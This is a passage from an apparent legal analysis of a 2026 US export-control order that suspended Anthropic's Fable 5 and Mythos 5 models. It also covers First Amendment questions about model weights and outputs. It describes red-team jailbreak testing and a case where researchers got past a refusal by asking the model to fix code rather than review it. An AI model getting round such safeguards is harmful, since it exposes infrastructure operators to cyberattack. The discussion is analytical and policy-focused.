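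The court considered the ban content-neutral because it targeted only what DeCSS did. The judges compared it to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would still be content-neutral if some of the keys had slogans on them. A content-neutral rule must serve a substantial interest without burdening "substantially more speech than is necessary". The defendants lost because they had suggested no way to share what DeCSS could teach people without also distributing the working tool.

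The judges also addressed the objection that a program harms nobody until someone chooses to use it. They adopted Kaplan's reasoning that a tool for bypassing security will be used once it is online, because so many people will bypass security if they can. This reasoning would be very useful to a government worried about AI-written exploits, because the attacker's own choices make Justice Brennan's standard so hard to meet.

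*Corley* is still good law in the Second Circuit, but it helps the government less when officials act without a specific statute, because Congress had banned tools like DeCSS and the court repeatedly deferred to that choice. The defendants also did not need an official's permission before publishing, so the ruling does not remove *Bernstein*'s objections to open-ended licensing.

### Whether model weights are speech

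The encryption cases do not settle whether model weights are speech. Snuffle's source code fits on fewer than four printed pages, and Bernstein wrote it for other cryptographers to read. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and the largest open models have trillions of them. Rozenshtein's argument that weights are usually not speech depends heavily on this difference.

Being hard to read does not by itself rule out protection, though. The Second Circuit called the ease of understanding a work "irrelevant" and asked instead whether code conveys information that a human can understand. Researchers do learn things from weights, but generally by running and measuring the model, as an engineer might study an engine. To win on this point, a developer would need, as Bernstein had, evidence from people in the field that they use the disputed material to communicate with one another.

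A better argument for protection starts from the developer's choices. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that AI companies exercise editorial control when they select training data, set alignment objectives (what the model should aim for) and shape the model's guardrails. Barthold relies on the Supreme Court's *NetChoice* decision and applies the argument in defense of a model's outputs. It could extend to weights, since training stores the results of those choices there.

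Even if a court accepted this, *Corley* suggests that the government could still restrict a dangerous function. The political opinions in a model's output might resemble the slogan on the skeleton key, and the model's ability to break into a hospital network would be the key itself. But the same weights produce both, so a ban on releasing them suppresses both. DeCSS had one function, so banning it suppressed little else.

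### Whether a model's outputs are speech

An order against hosted access raises a different question, because users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. The best-known ruling on model outputs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were speech that its users had a right to receive.

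In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the words produced by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model that produces text, are speech. The company had compared its chatbot to other protected media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Courthouse News quotes her.

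That is narrower than a ruling that outputs are unprotected. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called it a "punt". The free-speech group FIRE supported an early appeal, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. The parties settled before an appeals court could rule, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance.

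Two later disputes have not supplied it either. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow was contesting that defence in October. In Minnesota, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a state law that bans AI tools that create fake nude images and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported on October 2 that an appeals court had temporarily blocked the law, but a temporary block does not decide whether AI-generated images are speech.

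The main argument against protection is that nobody means what a chatbot says. The Columbia Journalism Review column's version comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who described language models as stitching words together by probability, without "communicative intent". On this view, there is no speaker whose freedom the government could violate.

Barthold's strongest reply relies on the listener's right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld. Barthold argues that Americans may encounter ideas and judge them for themselves, whatever the source. This seems the better argument for ordinary questions and answers, because a reader can learn from a text whether or not anyone intended it. It also fits *Corley*, where the court cared about the information that code conveys to people.

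The listener argument is much weaker when a model acts by itself. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit discussed its earlier *Vartuli* case, about software that told customers when to trade currencies. The sellers wanted customers to obey it mechanically, and the court had held that the First Amendment did not protect the software as marketed. The judges in *Corley* added that what a programmer communicates to a computer is never protected. If an AI agent writes an exploit and runs it against a water company's server, no person receives any information along the way, so a rule against that use would probably raise few First Amendment problems.

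Shutting down the whole model is harder to defend because it also stops harmless uses. Under *Corley*'s test, a developer could argue that a shutdown burdens far more speech than protecting infrastructure requires. In the June 2026 case, the government could answer that its directive covered only foreign nationals. Hoefer explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality.

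## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off both models for every customer within five hours. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had added a safeguard and made several promises.

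### The launch and the warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Blocked requests go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well. A user who got slightly past them would probably still reach only harmless material.

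Before the launch, outsiders working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, and specialist firms also failed, Anthropic said in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. The US government and the UK's AISI also tested the safeguards. AISI made some progress towards a jailbreak in its first testing period, according to a brief summary in Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*. CyberScoop noted on launch day that Anthropic had not said whether testers found partial jailbreaks. Anthropic warned at the launch that it probably could not make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

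Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies had also called officials by Friday morning.

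On Friday, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met to discuss the model. Officials then held three calls with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and that officials had misunderstood it. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

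The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Lutnick cited the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". He did not explain what had created that risk. A Bloomberg report, reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), found nothing in the letter to show why the restrictions were necessary. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

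### Why Americans lost access too

Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell an individual company that it now needs a licence for a specified transaction. The letter also covered deemed exports, so an engineer with a German passport at an Ohio hospital counted as a foreign recipient, just like a user in Berlin. Anthropic's own foreign employees also counted as foreign recipients.

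Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Blocking connections from abroad would not have identified foreigners inside the United States, and the order took effect immediately, which left no time to set up nationality checks. If Anthropic had kept serving people whose nationality it did not know, it would have risked the penalties in Lutnick's letter.

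Officials wanted a total shutdown. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the government had no clear power to stop Americans from using an American model at home. Export control was the strongest tool it could use immediately, and export controls work by separating foreign recipients from American ones. Lutnick's reply, if raised in court, would make it harder for the government to argue that its order left American users alone. Lawyers also dispute whether export-control law covers hosted models.

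### Two accounts of the risk

White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's account on X that weekend, and Anthropic gave its own in statements on June 12 and June 30. The remaining details came from unnamed sources on each side.

| Point in dispute | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | Anthropic gave assurances that officials soon doubted | The company told the government about the launch several times, and nobody objected |
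| The bypass | It unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities | It was narrow and exposed a few minor, known flaws |
| Other models | None exceeded the level that Mythos had set, so none was a comparable threat | Weaker public models could find the same flaws |
| The request on June 12 | Officials asked for hours for a fix or a withdrawal, and Amodei refused | Officials set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details |

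The administration's case starts from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skill, and two months later it sold the public a model of the same class behind a filter. If the filter failed, anyone could use those skills against a bank or a water company. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argued that if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, it could pose risks that, in other technologies, would prompt governments to intervene. A White House official told Politico that officials consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

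The Amazon report was probably not the only reason for the order. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but did not learn what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, after a dispute over which organisations had received Mythos Preview.

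Anthropic responded with tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request and describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, the researchers asked it to fix the code, and after several manual steps they had scripts that tested whether the fixes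 worked. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders do the same work every day.

More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The letter is weaker evidence about the bypass, since Moussouris said her colleagues had not yet read the paper. Its assessment of the models is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model.

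The security writer Bruce Schneier was more critical in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), writing that users had bypassed the restriction within days. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, because a safeguard can fail without letting anything dangerous through. The comparison with other models shows that weaker systems could produce Amazon's results, but not whether the same technique could have got harder work out of Fable 5, such as a chain of exploits that weaker models cannot write. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but it did not publish Amazon's report alongside its findings.

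Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular bypass. According to Christakis, the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. The more general worry about putting a Mythos-class model behind a filter is reasonable, but officials knew about that design before June 9, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

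### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan, though negotiations continued. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but that the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found its first changes inadequate. The company made more changes, and various agency heads gradually approved them.

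On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it presumably came back first because officials could choose who used it.

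Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker. Because this figure covers only one technique, it is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would withstand a new one. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. These extra refusals partly support Moussouris's earlier warning that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

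According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why they justified an emergency order. But according to the US official, CAISI demanded further changes, which suggests that it was less satisfied than Anthropic implies.

In the June 30 letter, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic, Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports:

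- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce can bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, objects that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

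Anthropic's announcement also promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others can find it. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. On the company's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low for capability, since other models could do the same work. A shared scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to debate on June 12.

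### Defenders, customers and allies

The shutdown took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that Anthropic had chosen to defend important systems. US partners on the approved list waited two weeks to get it back, and foreign partners waited longer. On July 3 Axios reported that it was still unclear when and how allied countries would get Anthropic's models. Nolan quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that British hospitals, companies and researchers were among the users of Fable 5.

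Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, argues that the order hurt defenders and did nothing to deter attackers, who can turn to Chinese models with fewer guardrails. After the models returned, Moussouris said she thought the shutdown had inconvenienced Chinese developers, who learn partly by distilling US models (training their own models on the outputs), but had not slowed them down. Neither she nor Rostoum cites an attack that succeeded because the models were off, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. The harm to defenders was probably modest, and it would have grown if the models had stayed off for months.

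Business customers had no warning of the suspension and no say in it. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that many contracts offer credits for short outages and a right to terminate for very long ones, and that the 18-day suspension fell between the two. They advise customers to plan for losing a model to a government order. Investors were also concerned, because US AI companies depend on selling their best models abroad. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that a lasting restriction would be "not great news for U.S. tech firms", according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026).

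European reactions were mostly about dependence on the United States. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI was now infrastructure as essential as electricity and that whoever controlled it could unplug it. The left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon talked about "a digital colony of the U.S.", and politicians on the right made similar complaints. A European Commission spokesperson said the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, but added that measures should not discriminate against partners. At the G7 summit on June 17, Amodei reportedly urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

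Several European politicians called the order a "kill switch". Christakis disagrees, because officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone and Americans lost access too. He is more critical of the foreign-national rule, which he considers a poor way to sort dangerous users from safe ones because it cut off a French expert protecting a power company but not an American criminal. A former US official similarly told The New York Times that it was "absurd" for Washington to allow exports of advanced AI chips to China while barring Canadians in the United States from a leading model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the larger problem was that Washington kept changing course, which undercut global efforts to govern AI.

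### Who reviewed the decision

In July, Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal sign-off (S&P Global, 2026). Other officials did take part informally, as the calls with Bessent and Cairncross show.

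Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. The letter arrived about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left little time for an evaluation. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was apparent the issue needed attention, but it is unclear from the account whether the tests were finished before Lutnick signed the letter. The approval process before the models returned was far more extensive than the process for shutting them down.

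Members of both parties questioned this approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. In the Senate, Democrat Mark Warner accepted that some frontier models might need export restrictions but wanted Congress to set up a predictable process for testing and approving them. Anthropic took a similar position on June 12, saying that the government should have statutory authority to block unsafe deployments and should base those decisions on technical facts.

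Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools" it can use if they do not follow the administration's voluntary route for new models. Lutnick expressed satisfaction with the result in a September interview, saying of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026).

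## Whether export-control law covers access to an AI model

Most customers used Fable 5 by sending requests to Anthropic's servers and reading the answers. Under the order of June 12, 2026, Anthropic needed an export licence to provide this service to a foreigner. Commerce had never before claimed that such a service required a licence, and most lawyers who have analysed the order doubt that export law covers it. A court might still have let the order stand, because Congress left judges very little power to review export decisions.

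### The Act and the regulations

Judge Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, dates the first comprehensive peacetime system of US export controls to 1949. Later statutes were temporary, and when one lapsed, presidents used emergency powers to keep the rules in force. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

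The Act lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The detailed rules, in the Export Administration Regulations, cover sending an item out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another (a re-export) and handing it over within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). They also cover deemed exports, in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so a German engineer with a green card could have received the models without a licence.

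The Act's statement of policy lists the disruption of critical infrastructure, along with terrorism and the spread of weapons, as a reason to control exports. Concern about threats to power grids or hospitals is therefore a legitimate ground for using the Act, but it does not make a transaction an export.

Commerce publishes most of its licence requirements, but "is informed" letters are private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China. They usually concern specific buyers, and a broader public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign buyer and applied to re-exports and in-country transfers as well as direct exports, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's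 Claude Mythos 5*.

### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, including 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which requires Commerce to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

The provision allows "interim controls", including "informing a person that a license is required for export", so an "is informed" letter is a proper way to use it. But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, as FindLaw reproduces it, the President leads an interagency process to identify the technology. The process must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would keep it from spreading. It must also include a period for public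 notice and comment.

Commerce could not have done all this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the three days between their launch and the letter. Kessler, the BIS head, confirmed that no interagency review of the order took place. The government could answer that an earlier process had identified a wider category, such as advanced AI, but it has not publicly cited one. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. They also asked whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

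The government's best reply is that interim controls would be of little use in an emergency if officials had to collect public comments first. That is sensible as policy but fits the text badly, because the interim controls appear to cover the period after the government has identified a technology and before it has written a full regulation.

Section 4817 also requires Commerce to consider which countries already face export restrictions, who is likely to use the technology, and for what. There is little sign that Commerce did so, since the order treated Canada like Russia.

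### Military intelligence and the named countries

The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inform a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence will get the item. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds the countries in two restricted groups, which include Iran and North Korea.

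The regulation defines "military-intelligence end use" narrowly, as developing, operating or repairing certain listed military items in support of a military intelligence organisation. Using a model to break into a hospital network does not obviously qualify. But Commerce can also act on the risk that an item will reach such an organisation, for example Russia's GRU, and this part of the rule applies "wherever located". That is the government's better argument. An intelligence officer can open an account from almost anywhere under a false name, so a ban on customers in China and Russia would be easy to evade.

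Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the law firm found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. It is also hard to see how a ban on all foreign access concerns "specific exports". The order even cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

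Applying for licences would probably not have helped Anthropic much, because officials review applications under the same regulation with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for a sale to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, but not for a subscription sold to a customer in Toronto.

Both provisions let Commerce require a licence for an export, re-export or transfer, but neither changes what counts as an export. The order therefore still depended on whether Anthropic was exporting, re-exporting or transferring anything.

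### Whether a model is "technology"

The Act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. The regulations say "required" instead of "necessary". Under both definitions, information becomes controlled technology through its connection to another item, such as a blueprint's connection to a machine. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not identify what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary or required for.

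The regulations list "models" among their examples of technology, but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before anyone had this kind of model in mind. The firm believes that before the June letter, Commerce had never classed a whole AI model as controlled technology, as distinct from the model's source code or weights.

The weights are the easiest part to bring under export law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself". But weights could also count as software. Deemed exports cover technology and source code but not object code, which is the version a computer executes. If a court decided that weights were more like object code, Anthropic could show them to a foreign employee in California without making a deemed export, though sending them abroad could still be an export.

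### Whether answering a prompt is an export

An Anthropic customer does not receive the model's weights, its source code or a description of how it works. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange of prompts and answers as a release of the model's technology. The essay relies partly on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained what counts as a release. Under that rule, inspecting an item counts only if it reveals controlled technology, so a brief look may not be enough. "Theoretical or potential access" is not enough either.

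Commerce had also published three advisory opinions on cloud computing, in which customers use software or computing power on someone else's machines. In the first, its Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing power was not subject to the regulations, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. Sending controlled software or technical instructions along with the service could still be an export.

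The second opinion, from 2011, dealt with foreign IT staff working for cloud companies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013), the bureau's general position was that the provider is not the exporter of data that customers store and retrieve. On that reasoning, a foreign administrator's access to a customer's data is not a deemed export by the provider.

The third opinion is the closest to the Anthropic case. A company asked about an online store whose customers used programs on its US servers without downloading them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software, even when a foreign government used a restricted type of encryption program. Users sent data to the server, where the program processed it and returned the results, much as happens when a person uses Fable 5. DeButts (2014) thought the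 opinion completed the explanation of how companies could sell online software abroad without triggering licence requirements.

The opinions do not settle the matter. Each one answers a particular company's questions, and the 2009 opinion said that different facts could lead to different obligations. It also described a provider that could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model itself and screens requests. The 2014 opinion said that there "may be export of technology in this context", so the government could argue that some export controls apply. But companies had relied on the opinions for years, and when Mayer Brown wrote on June 30, all three were still on the bureau's website and Commerce had not told the cloud industry of any change in its position.

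Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use and had passed the House in January. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that existing law did not cover remote use. The inference is reasonable but would carry little weight in court. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected a similar argument about another export bill in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Judge Katsas explained that Congress might amend a law simply to end a dispute about its meaning, and that a bill that has not become law creates no clear legal command.

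### The government's best replies

One reply is that access lets customers copy a model indirectly through distillation, by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies do this to Claude. If distillation can transfer most of a model's abilities, the government could argue that access amounts to a slow release of the model's technology.

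The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to something like its source code. Distillation may turn out to be easier than that kind of reverse engineering, so the comparison is not decisive. But even if the distillation argument succeeded, it would mainly support controls on customers who send huge numbers of questions, and would do little to explain why one developer in Toronto needed a licence to debug an app.

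Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If Fable 5 writes instructions that someone needs to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, those instructions could meet the definition. The release would be clear, because the user receives the text. The argument also fits officials' fear about what the model would write for an attacker.

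The letter, however, restricted the models and did not mention any category of answer. Almost nothing Fable 5 wrote had to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein points out that, on this theory, a ban on all access makes sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. The Harvard essay adds that the answers did not exist when Lutnick signed the letter, so access to the model was at most potential access to them.

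Commerce might have had a stronger case if it had regulated the service directly. Its rules restrict some activities of US persons even when they export nothing. Under the 2009 cloud opinion, a provider could need a licence if it knew its service would directly assist certain missile or chemical and biological weapons work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended these restrictions to specific activities in support of military intelligence. Commerce could use them to try to stop Anthropic from serving the GRU without arguing that an answer is an export. But this approach requires a connection to military intelligence, so it would not have justified cutting off every foreigner either.

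### The exclusion for published software

The regulations do not cover software that its makers have already published. The Harvard essay calls this exclusion "a plausible out" for Anthropic, because so many people had access to Fable 5.

The argument seems weaker than the essay suggests. Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 but never published the weights or the code, so customers could use the model but not get a copy. Anthropic's main defence would be that customers never receive the model, so it could not easily also argue that it had published the model to them. The exclusion fits an open-weight model much better. Mythos 5, which only a few partners could use, would not qualify on any reading.

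### Three people under the same letter

The strength of the government's claim depended on who was using the models and how.

| Person | What the letter required | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian developer sending prompts from Toronto | Anthropic needed a licence to give the developer access | Weak, because the model stays in the United States |
| A French employee of Anthropic in San Francisco, on a work visa, with access to the weights | Anthropic needed a licence to let the employee keep that access | Fairly strong on release, but doubtful under the two provisions cited |
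| A US citizen using Fable 5 in Ohio | Nothing | None |

In the Toronto developer's case, the government would have to show that either the model or some controlled technology had left the country. The 2014 cloud opinion is direct evidence against the claim that the model left. Whether controlled technology left depends on what the developer asked for. A request for help with a payroll program would produce nothing that export law controls, but a request for a working exploit might.

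The San Francisco employee can inspect and perhaps copy the weights, so this access probably is a release of technology. The government would still need to explain why a French engineer posed a military-intelligence risk and show that it had properly identified the technology. The restriction may also have been counterproductive. Rozenshtein warned that it could keep some researchers needed to fix the safeguards from working on the model.

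Axios reported that Lutnick's June 26 letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. Both products run on the same model, so for four days the French employee could apparently work on that model as Mythos 5 but not as Fable 5.

The Ohio user lost access only because Anthropic could not tell this user apart from a foreigner. If the company had kept the models running and served foreigners by mistake, it might have owed a civil penalty even if it did not know their nationality. In the case Millett decided, Commerce had accused FedEx of helping to ship aircraft parts to restricted buyers in France and Pakistan. FedEx's screening software flagged a customer only if the name matched the government's list exactly. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued over the department's view that a company can owe civil penalties for aiding a violation it did not know about.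 The D.C. Circuit sided with Commerce.

### Other powers the government might have used

Commerce could have put the models, or models with similar abilities, on its public control list. Each entry on the list describes an item and the reasons for controlling it, so the rule would have applied to every developer and answered the complaint that Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category, 0Y521, once officials have identified the technical features that concern them.

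The Biden administration created a list entry for model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". The Harvard essay describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers only to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Lutnick did not rely on it. The June letter restricted access to hosted models, so it went further than the rule, which covered weights and which the Trump administration had rejected as too burdensome. A new list entry for weights would not by itself make remote use an export either.

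Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the President can declare a national emergency and then block a wide range of dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury uses these powers for sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. IEEPA therefore reaches services more easily than export law does. An existing order, Executive Order 13873, concerns foreign threats to American information technology, but the Harvard essay considers it a poor fit because it was meant for imports and requires agencies to identify foreign adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

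IEEPA's Berman Amendment stops the President from using the law to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. The Harvard essay says Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify. The case is stronger for the answers than for the model, since they are mostly text for people to read, although an exploit that runs by itself is harder to compare to a book.

This exception limits the power that Lutnick used, though the essay treats it as a limit that the export regulations lack. The regulations do generally lack it, but section 4817 forbids Commerce to use that section to control any technology "described in section 1702(b)", the part of IEEPA that contains the Berman Amendment. If a court decided that Fable 5 was informational material, Commerce could not have restricted it as an emerging technology.

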